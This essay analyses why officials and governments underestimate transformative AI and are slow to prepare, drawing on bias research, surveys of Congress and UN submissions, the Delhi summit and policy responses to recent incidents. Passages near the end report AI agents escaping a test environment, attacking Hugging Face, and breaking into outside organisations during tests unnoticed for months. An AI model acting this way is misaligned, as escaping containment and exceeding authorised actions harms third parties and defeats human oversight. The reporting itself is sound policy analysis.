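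Researchers have since found that the error depends on how they present the data. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. They varied the amount of noise, the scale of the vertical axis (linear or logarithmic), and whether people answered by pointing to a spot or naming a number. People extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, as measurements of AI are.

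Changing the axis only partly solves the problem. The editorial *Highlights in psychology* summarises an experiment by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, *Is my visualization better than yours?*, in which people misjudged where growth was heading on linear axes and made more mistakes describing what the graph showed on logarithmic ones. A short maths lesson helped with both. Timmers and Wagenaar had more success in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) by showing growth as a falling number. For example, population growth can be shown as a shrinking amount of land per person.

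People also don't notice that they are bad at judging exponential growth. In the experiment behind *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants strongly overestimated their accuracy, even though they had a financial incentive to be accurate.

None of these experiments was about AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function", but it doesn't test the idea. The paper extrapolates from a seven-month doubling time to predict AI about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, but cautions that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. It is also unclear what "5,000 times more capable" would mean for someone deciding whether to hire a caseworker.

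There is better evidence that people have underestimated AI, whatever the reason. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Their forecasts were too low. They were too low again in a follow-up for 2023, and AI experts were even further off. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, the experts came closer than the superforecasters, so neither group is reliably more accurate.

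But exponential growth bias may not explain these errors. Test scores are percentages, so they can't grow exponentially for long. Some of the surprises were also sudden jumps that no one could have predicted by extending a curve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of a test on which the best models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024. The test was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored more than 75% on it.

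### Nothing to compare it with

Roser counts only two precedents for transformative AI, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Both took generations, and nobody alive remembers either. He suggests imagining a family of hunter-gatherers from 20,000 years ago on a modern flight. This shows how much technology can change the world, but it doesn't help anyone picture the next change.

Lack of experience matters because people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from flood insurance. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that Americans buy more of it in the year after a flood and then gradually drop it, although one flood is weak evidence of when the next will come. If people lose interest in a danger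 they have lived through, they are unlikely to keep worrying about one that nobody has experienced.

Ignoring unprecedented events is often sensible, because most things that have never happened won't happen soon. An official who compares AI with thousands of earlier inventions will conclude that it almost certainly won't start a new industrial revolution. If she compares it with the steam engine and electricity, she will be much less sure. She can reach either conclusion without miscalculating, and she can't determine from the history of technology which comparison to use.

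When people do try to imagine a future with human-level AI, their stories tend to sound contrived or silly because, as Roser mentions in a note, any particular story needs many other assumptions about the world. A story about a tax office run by machines, for example, has to mention who owns the machines and what the former staff now do. A reader who finds one of those details ridiculous may also reject the idea that machines could run the office.

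People may also expect AI to resemble a person. Roser thinks "human-level" AI would be far better than people at many things, yet fail in ways no person would, like the image generator that drew a horse with five legs. Someone who pictures an artificial colleague may see such a mistake and decide that the technology is hopeless. There is some evidence for this reaction. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people became especially reluctant to use an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. However, those experiments tested whether people would rely on a simple, existing forecasting tool, not whether they believed in a future one.

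### An idea from the cinema

Most people first came across human-like machines in films. Roser says it is natural to react to a serious forecast about them as we would to one about vampires, werewolves or zombies. Because we think of the idea as entertainment, an official who raises it in a meeting has to persuade her colleagues to take it seriously before they will consider whether it is true.

A film is poor evidence for a forecast, because screenwriters choose plots for excitement, but it isn't evidence against the forecast either. In 1865 Jules Verne published a novel about a trip to the moon, and the novel had no effect on whether rockets could get there.

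This explanation has the least evidence of the five. Roser offers it as an observation and doesn't cite an experiment. It also seems to conflict with the availability heuristic, because the vivid examples of powerful AI in films ought to make it seem more likely. Researchers could test the explanation by writing the same forecast in two versions, one with words such as "superintelligence" and one that describes only tasks and dates, and asking people how likely they find it.

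### Fear without anything to do

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people respond to a frightening warning by judging how serious the danger is and whether they can do anything about it. When the danger seems serious, people who know what to do try to reduce it, while those who feel helpless try to manage their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or denying that there is a problem.

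The evidence supports this theory's optimistic prediction better than its pessimistic one. In a 2015 review, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people in total. They found that frightening messages generally worked, and worked better when they told people what they could do. They found no circumstances in which such messages backfired. Most of this research was about health, where the recommended action may be as simple as getting vaccinated. It is harder for an individual to act on a warning about losing human control over AI.

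In *Import AI 410*, a 2025 issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark of Anthropic says he thinks people who fear that AI could end the world often don't realise "how completely crazy they sound", and have too little empathy for the policymakers they are trying to convince. He imagines a senior policymaker who has spent the morning on a war in Europe, possible inflation, tension between the United States and China, and seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD tells her that something like a god will arrive in two years and everyone will die unless she makes it her priority.

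Even if a politician is willing to listen, Clark points out, her staff are already overworked, so learning about AI takes time away from helping constituents with medical problems or jobs. Some of the experts she consults tell her that AI is mostly nonsense, others that it is very important and she mustn't regulate it, and others that it will probably kill everyone. Each group thinks the others started from the wrong assumptions.

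Every option also makes somebody angry. Export controls cost a large industry money. A new institute needs staff or funds that other deserving groups wanted. If a policymaker negotiates voluntary promises, the companies will have more negotiators and better information than she does, and her critics will say that industry has captured her. A new law would use up most of her political favours, and opponents would examine its effects for years.

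If she somehow does all of it, she may avert a catastrophe that most people had never heard of and few others expected. In Clark's story, she goes back to the young adviser, who thanks her for doing the minimum and says the danger has since grown.

By Witte's theory, this adviser is doing almost everything wrong, because he makes the danger sound as large as possible and then tells the official that her efforts barely count. He could at least have given her a task she could finish, such as a ten-page memo on the tax base. Clark invented the conversation, so it isn't evidence of how often advocates behave like this, but he presumably drew on his years of talking to policymakers on behalf of an AI company.

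### The cost of speaking first

Even people who are convinced of the danger sometimes avoid mentioning it. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that works on AI safety, describes seeing this happen when about ten civil society groups prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of the groups had already signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, and he says they took catastrophic risks seriously in private. But their final text referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks and named none, not even cyberattack.

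The groups left the risks out of the letter because they wanted it to gain them access, and they worried that officials would stop reading when they reached a risk they didn't believe in. CeSIA spent two weeks pushing for the text to name the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. Its head admits that he has done something similar. CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its website to look more like an established institution, which he now regards as a mistake.

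He is an advocate who wants donors to spend more on work like his own, a conflict of interest he acknowledges. He doesn't name the other groups, so nobody can ask them for their version. But he calls their decision defensible, and people who exaggerate a story don't usually defend the other side.

He also sees self-censorship in the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI. About 7% raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1% discussed extinction or anything comparable. This is weaker evidence, because the organisations may simply have been more worried about other things.

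This kind of silence can mislead the people who keep it. Each group knows its own fears but sees only what the others publish. After reading nine cautious letters, it concludes that the other groups aren't very worried and that mentioning extinction would look eccentric. So it writes a cautious letter too, which gives the other groups the same impression. Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when most members of a group privately think one thing and wrongly believe that the others think something else. An official who reads all ten letters will reasonably infer that even AI safety groups aren't alarmed.

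The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on one person in such a situation. Suppose one of the ten groups would name the risk even if nobody else did, another would do so once one group had, another once two had, and so on. Then all ten will speak. But if the first group stays silent, the other nine will too, even though they haven't changed their minds.

The best evidence that people misread each other on this scale comes from climate policy. In a 2022 study, Gregg Sparkman and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 Americans. Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies, but people estimated that support at only 37% to 43%. Nobody seems to have measured the same gap among officials who think about transformative AI. A parliament could measure it cheaply with an anonymous survey that asked members how worried they were and how worried they thought their colleagues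 were.

The first people to speak also risk embarrassment. A minister who warned in 2023 that powerful AI might arrive within twenty years will look foolish to some voters in 2028 if life goes on as usual, even though her forecast would still have fifteen years left.

### How far a conversation changes minds

The head of CeSIA thinks many policymakers have never had a serious conversation about these risks. He doesn't expect one conversation to achieve much, and cites research in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation with a canvasser shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

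The 0.08 figure is correct, but it is more useful to know which conversations produced it. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2020) report three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect. The 0.08 shift, which lasted at least four months, came from otherwise identical conversations in which canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging. The effect was the same in the second experiment and half as large in the third, where canvassers telephoned voters.

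Kalla and Broockman suggest that arguments fail because people want to protect their self-image. Someone who gives in to an argument has to admit she was wrong, and may feel manipulated. Stories seem less like attempts to persuade, and they are harder to rebut. If this applies to AI, advocates who rely on graphs and formal arguments are using the method that did worst.

The evidence on immigration may not apply to AGI. Voters already have strong feelings about immigration, while many officials have hardly any settled opinion about AGI and so have less to defend. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI, five headlines made people more worried about a catastrophe, though the researchers asked them immediately rather than four months later.

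The method would also be difficult to copy. A follow-up paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023), found support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question. But nobody has yet lived through transformative AI. An advocate could bring along an engineer who dealt with the attack on Hugging Face, or a translator who lost her clients to a chatbot, but their stories would be about existing AI.

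### Biases in favour of belief

People who believe that transformative AI is near have biases too. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* says evidence that people overestimate what AI can do is "abundant" across professional settings. It cites a 2026 study in which unreliable AI advice could make people three times less accurate and leave them twice as confident. Because this research concerns AI tools that people use at work, it is more directly about AI than nearly all the evidence of bias among doubters. A minister who has just watched a chatbot write a flawless speech may overrate its successor for the same reason she would trust its legal advice too much.

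Adding detail to a forecast can make it seem more likely, when it should make it seem less likely. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a suspension would follow. The second group gave the higher estimate, which can't be right, because every future with both events includes a suspension. *AI 2027* and similar scenarios contain hundreds of details. Roser worries that such details make a story sound silly, but they may make it more convincing to a reader who already half believes it.

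Knowing about exponential growth bias can also lead people to see exponentials everywhere, or to expect exponential growth to last longer than it does. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all of the usual examples of exponential growth eventually run into limits. A logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, may therefore be a better guide to the long run. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's data and found that the fastest growth was already over.

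Events since then have gone against Ge and colleagues. Rises should get smaller once the fastest growth is over, but METR's record at 80% reliability more than doubled this spring, a larger rise than all the previous ones combined. Still, they wanted to show that the same data can fit very different futures, and one more measurement doesn't change that. They said they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast.

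Kalla and Broockman's point about self-image applies to believers as well. Someone who has spent ten years preparing for AGI, or who owns shares in a company building it, would find it painful to conclude that AGI is a century away. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take jobs at AI companies, where they mostly meet others who expect it. A sceptic in such an office may keep quiet and assume she is the only one, just as a worried official in a ministry does.

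### When doubt is sound judgement

Officials have good reason to be wary of people who promise a technological revolution. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Since then, enthusiasts have announced that nuclear power, nanotechnology, blockchain and the metaverse would change everything. An official who dismissed every such claim without examining it would have been right nearly every time and saved a lot of public money.

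Her rule is weak because it gives the same answer whatever the evidence. It would have worked well for most of the past sixty years, but it would fail in the one case where the claim was true. It is a good starting point for somebody who knows nothing else about a technology, but an official who has METR's measurements and the researchers' forecasts should adjust her estimate, even if she ends up only slightly less sceptical.

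A policymaker can't judge whether a forecast about AI is right by explaining why people believe or doubt it. C. S. Lewis complained in the 1940s about people who assume an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how he came to be so silly. An advocate does this if he tells a doubter that she doesn't understand exponentials, and so does a doubter who tells an advocate that he has read too many novels. Both might be right about the other's psychology without learning anything about when AI will be able to do a caseworker's job.

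These explanations are more useful when people apply them to themselves. Suppose two permanent secretaries decline to commission a study of transformative AI. One says that companies have missed deadlines like this before, that her department's own trial of AI saved hardly any time, and that she will reconsider if a system can handle a month of real cases without help. The other says that the idea sounds like a film. The second may still turn out to be right, but only the first has given reasons that somebody could check and said what would change her mind.

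## What keeps governments from acting on it

An official who takes transformative AI seriously still needs supportive colleagues, money and a reason to act before an election, and all three are hard to find.

### How many officials engage at all

In one informal survey, the author spent a few hundred dollars having Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from autumn 2025, search the web for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored the statements for how seriously each member took AGI, how much they feared for humanity's survival, and how much they focused on competition with China. The author compared the scores with a measure of how left- or right-wing each member is.

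Roughly 20 members of Congress, under 4%, seemed to take AGI seriously, and they were split evenly between the parties. The published list has ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders. The members most worried about humanity's survival were mostly Democrats, but there were too few of them to draw firm conclusions about party differences.

Claude found no substantial statements from 151 members, who may have views they haven't published. The author admits that GPT-4o's scores are noisy. A bigger problem is the loose standard for getting on the list. One representative is quoted saying only that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which Narayanan and Kapoor could accept. Seven of the 21 seem to worry mainly about losing a race to China, and wanting to build AGI first is different from planning for what it would do.

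NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* drew on members' statements and bills and found that views now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans preferring a hands-off approach. The two surveys are compatible, since members of both parties may be equally likely to notice AGI and still disagree about regulation.

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, written in mid-2026, the head of CeSIA reports a higher count of 40 current members who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. He credits a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, which, according to Legis1, lobbies for AGI preparedness and so has a reason to want a high number. Members can also mention AGI without taking it seriously, so we can't conclude that interest has doubled since the first survey.

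He adds that the number has risen from "a handful" in early 2023 and doubles roughly every 5.5 months. Those figures are inconsistent, because four members doubling at that rate for 40 months would become about 600, more than Congress has. Growing from four members to 40 in that time means doubling about once a year. He counts only about three members who push for safety even when they lose something by it.

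Some members of Congress have been blunt when they do speak. At a House hearing on China in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said the film's robot army was a form of AGI (transcript, U.S. Congress, 2025). Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that anybody who felt no urgency was "not paying attention" (Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*). At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction" (article reposted by the Office of Rep. Min).

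### What 1,534 submissions left out

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and invited written submissions beforehand. CeSIA searched all 1,534 submissions for particular words.

| Term | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Biorisk | 32 | 2% |
| "Superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
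| "Takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

The search matched exact strings, so it missed submissions that described a danger in other words. The 7% figure for loss of control comes from a reader who had Claude check the submissions for the idea instead. Claude flagged 108, including the African Union's and one from South Korea's AI Safety Institute. CeSIA's head accepted the correction for loss of control but not for extinction, which hardly any submissions mentioned.

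These figures describe officials only indirectly. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that civil society sent the largest share of submissions and that more than half of them came from Asia and Africa. Many submitters probably wrote about the problems they work on.

Others left out catastrophe because they think it is the wrong subject. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat" and wanted the UN to focus on human accountability and legal liability. CCG and GNI (2026) asked the UN to move beyond "frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and prioritize cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. Some advocates do censor themselves, but a word count can't distinguish them from people who, like Bryson, have considered the idea and rejected it.

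### Little reward for preparing

A representative elected this November serves until January 2029. Dean Ball guesses that someone will first build AI that can work for months and learn from experience between 2029 and 2035. If he is right, she can leave the problem to her successor. Kokotajlo's forecast of mid-2028 falls within her term, but it moved by more than a year in a single update, and few politicians would plan a term around it.

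Voters give policymakers little reason to plan ahead. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

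The $15 figure comes from disasters such as floods and storms, so it shouldn't be applied to AI. The finding that voters give little reward for preparation probably carries over better, because preparation that works leaves them with nothing to notice. It may even understate the problem. People in a flood-prone county at least know what a levee is for, but few voters have thought about what would happen to the unemployment fund if software did most office work. Still, governments do build levees, so a weak reward makes preparation less likely without preventing it. A minister can still fund a cheap study that won't affect how anyone votes.

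Lobbying influences which problems officials hear about. CeSIA's head cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. Industry didn't get everything it wanted, since EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December. Companies also don't always ask for less regulation, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for binding rules. But officials who meet industry seven times as often as civil society will hear a lot about compliance costs.

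Few people work on the other side. The head of CeSIA estimates that about 500 people work on AI safety governance worldwide, and that the United States has roughly 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thinks perhaps five people in France regularly discuss AI risks with politicians and journalists. He has an interest in raising money for advocacy, but his estimates would have to be very wrong for the field to be large.

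Governments also lack people who can check what they hear. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on technical questions. In the last Congress, the Senate held three private briefings on AI for all senators and nine closed forums, but Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* points out that many of the advances they covered are now obsolete. Congress does have some members with technical knowledge, including Representatives Bill Foster, who used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, and Don Beyer, who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. But CeSIA's head says he has met people in charge of AI for a government who didn't know what a jailbreak is (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules).

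Officials without their own experts depend on AI companies for information, and they have good reason to distrust those companies. When the head of CeSIA brought up Anthropic's Mythos model in ministerial offices, people asked whether it was just hype. He conceded that Anthropic is very good at marketing but argued that the trend is real anyway. A company can't easily fix this by producing more evidence, because officials have the same reason to distrust that evidence.

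### What happened in Delhi

The AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 showed how these obstacles work between countries. It was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 with a closed meeting about AI's dangers. India admitted 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls the summit more of a trade show than a policy conference.

The hosts' priorities were getting AI to more people, supporting economic development and making AI work in India's 22 languages. Many delegates also wanted "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. The Delhi Declaration, which the United States signed along with 91 countries and international organisations, is mainly about sharing AI's benefits and refers to voluntary, non-binding frameworks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said his government "totally" rejected global governance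 of AI. He also promoted American chips and models as a way for other countries to gain "strategic autonomy".

The summit still covered safety. Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report*, and several panels discussed how to test AI systems. But Ball, who attended, found that AGI wasn't considered a respectable topic. In Hyperdimensional's *The Moving and the Still*, he lists three claims that people around him treated as obvious: that the winners in AI would be those who spread small models fastest, that small models were catching up with the best ones, and that progress at the frontier was levelling off. At the same summit, Sam Altman said that the world wasn't prepared and that he now expected a faster takeoff than he had before.

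Ball says the delegates knew about the American arguments and chose to deny their importance, for two reasons. First, if the arguments are right, their countries' plans may be worthless, and denial is an early stage of grief. Second, elites in many countries see AGI as an imperialist idea and reject it to resist American dominance, since they won't need the Americans if the future belongs to small local models.

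Anton Leicht, who wrote a report with Ball for the summit and agrees with him about AI, offers a different explanation in *The Delhi Gap*. He thinks the delegates would say that the people predicting superintelligence are trying to sell it to them. American companies want government contracts, and the American government wants the world to depend on American technology. Governments feel able to refuse because they think they are in a buyer's market and can always come back later. Leicht warns that this could change quickly if computing power becomes scarce, and a country that refused a deal this year might then be begging for access.

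These explanations predict different reactions, although neither Ball nor Leicht tested them. If delegates resent American dominance, they should be hostile to a warning from an American professor who owns no AI shares and advises no company, but listen to one from an Indian entrepreneur selling local AI. If they instead distrust salesmen, the reverse should hold. CeSIA's head hopes that advocates independent of American companies would do better, which is plausible under either explanation as long as the advocates aren't American.

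Many delegates may also simply have weighed the claims and disagreed. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption matters more than invention would have fitted in well at Delhi, and Narayanan isn't resisting American dominance. A minister whose country has no leading AI company may also reasonably spend a week on translation and public services rather than superintelligence, since she can influence only the first two.

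Ball says countries that don't adopt the most advanced AI quickly will fall dangerously behind. Most of that AI is American and Ball is a former White House official, so his advice sounds a lot like the sales pitch the delegates distrusted. Leicht's advice is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch. He wants countries to hold on to companies that supply something AI developers need, such as chipmaking equipment. A government that expects AI to remain ordinary might sell such a company to a great power for a sum that looks generous but turns out to be tiny. Officials can ask for a valuation that allows for superintelligence even if they don't believe in it.

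### After Mythos

People who have given up on persuading governments often hope that a warning event, such as an incident or demonstration, will show officials the danger is real. Two events this year tested that hope.

In the spring, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews and arranged for the government to get early access to the most capable models (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). The order also required agencies to develop a classified way of testing models and to work with companies on a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the order went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry, though it was formally voluntary.

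So Mythos did prompt the American government to act quickly. CeSIA's head concedes that Mythos and the subsequent meeting between Anthropic and the White House may have done more for awareness than all the campaign groups combined. But he adds that the order almost failed and didn't address biological risks or loss of control. In his own meetings, officials became more interested in cybersecurity, but their interest didn't extend to other risks. Similarly, a declaration by ministers of the G7, a club of rich democracies, included cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but left out loss of control.

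He wrote that before the public knew about the July incidents, which were harder to classify as ordinary cybersecurity because the attackers were AI systems that nobody had told to attack those targets. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment before attacking Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, and that it had failed to notice for months.

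### After July

American legislators responded within weeks. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold immediate hearings with the companies' chief executives under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and wrote that Congress had "completely failed to respond". George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed that the government track how fast AI is speeding up research inside the companies. His office said that no federal agency knew about the July attack in advance.

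Others wanted more. Sanders announced his bill in September and, according to Axios, became the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion piece, mentions a bipartisan proposal called the FRONTIER Act to oversee the most advanced systems. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said he was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats" (Semafor). Companies and campaign groups were commenting on the draft before the public had seen it.

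Like Sanders's bill, any of these that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse, and the sponsors will have to start again.

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". A few days later he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

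An external auditor could be useful, since CeSIA's head and Ball both complain that nobody checks the companies' promises. But the company most likely to need an audit also has the most reason to choose an auditor who will miss problems, and the accord has no penalty for doing so. The obvious test would come when an auditor objects to a release worth billions of dollars.

The EU already had binding rules when the Hugging Face attack came, because legislators had begun working on them years earlier. The AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the code of practice that companies can use to comply with it lists loss of control as a risk they must assess. The Commission gained the power to enforce this part of the law on 2 August.

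It is much less clear that the incidents changed what Europe did. On 27 July, two weeks after the attack, a law took effect that postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring until December 2027 or later. The Commission had proposed the delay in 2025, and those duties have little to do with runaway agents, but nobody reconsidered the timetable either. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gathered senior officials outside Brussels to discuss priorities for 2027. Satariano and Kang report in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* that her new AI czar, the chair of Siemens, presented ways to use the technology for economic gain there, while others raised its dangers. CeSIA's head had already found that Mythos mostly strengthened Europe's push for technological sovereignty. Europeans who learn that an American company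 has a dangerous model may conclude that Europe needs one too.

China's government agreed to talk with the United States about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called an AI dialogue. The channel could prevent a disaster if an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital and each government had to work out whether the other had ordered it, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. We can't tell how much the events of July contributed to the agreement, because many other things affect relations between the countries and Fortune had reported in early August that the two leaders would discuss AI risk.

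### Was cyber the only lesson?

After Mythos, officials seem to have learned mainly that AI is good at hacking. After July, they drew a broader lesson. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes lawmakers in both parties proposing policies amid concern that developers were losing control of their models. Whitesides wants to monitor AI that speeds up AI research, and Cruz's draft covers biological and nuclear threats. CeSIA's complaint therefore no longer describes Congress, though it may still be true of the ministries CeSIA visits.

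Officials have adopted narrower measures than they have proposed. The executive order and the accord are voluntary, and the broader bills haven't passed. None of the measures that followed these events deals with the economic effects of transformative AI, such as those on the tax base or the unemployment fund. Casar and his colleagues mentioned that AI could displace millions of workers, but they asked for hearings, not a plan. This isn't surprising, because officials can't learn from a hacked company how a treasury would cope with falling wages. Warning events will probably lead governments to prepare mostly for a repeat of the last event rather than for transformative AI more broadly.

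The campaigner Holly Elmore has suggested that a warning event changes people's minds only if they already believe such an event would be a sign of danger, can quickly recognise it, and can see what to do next. The July attack met the first two conditions for many legislators, since an AI system that leaves its test and attacks a company is easy to understand. It didn't meet the third, because the obvious next step was a hearing, a monitoring system, an auditor or a ban, depending on whom an official asked.

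Leicht thinks demonstrations of what AI can do will never be enough to change minds, because believers see confirmation in them and sceptics see hype. He expects real harm to do that, but so long after the technology arrives that governments will act far too late. This year's Mythos demonstration suggests he is partly wrong, since it led to an executive order within months. But cybersecurity agencies already existed and knew what to do with a hacking tool, whereas no agency has a similar routine for a model that could replace its own caseworkers.

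### Planning that nobody has to defend

Some planning has gone ahead without a disaster or much publicity. The defence authorisation law that Trump signed in December 2025 required the Defense Department to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study where AI is heading, including towards AGI, and draw up a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling systems more advanced than today's. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

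This was a short section in an enormous bill that Congress passes every year, so a member who would have been embarrassed to give a speech about AGI could vote for it with almost no political risk. Congress also gave the job to a department that routinely plans for unlikely wars, where nobody has to explain that considering a possibility doesn't mean expecting it.

Governments can also continue the work under a new name. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which sounds friendlier to business. Brookings notes that the center still convenes an international network of safety institutes.

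Quiet planning has drawbacks. The public can't easily judge a classified test or a steering committee whose discussions they never hear, and a plan that no politician has defended is easy to cancel. The choice of department also affects which questions get asked. Military planners will ask how to use AGI and how to stop an enemy from using it, but they are unlikely to ask what should replace income tax.

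Publicity without a crisis has also worked at least once. Samuel Buteau, who was the only person working on Canada for the campaign group ControlAI, persuaded members of parliament from several parties to sign a public statement about superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. CeSIA's head reports this as a success for advocacy, but hearings are far from a policy. Still, the signatories had told their voters and colleagues about their worries, which makes it easier for the next member to ask a treasury official what the government would do.
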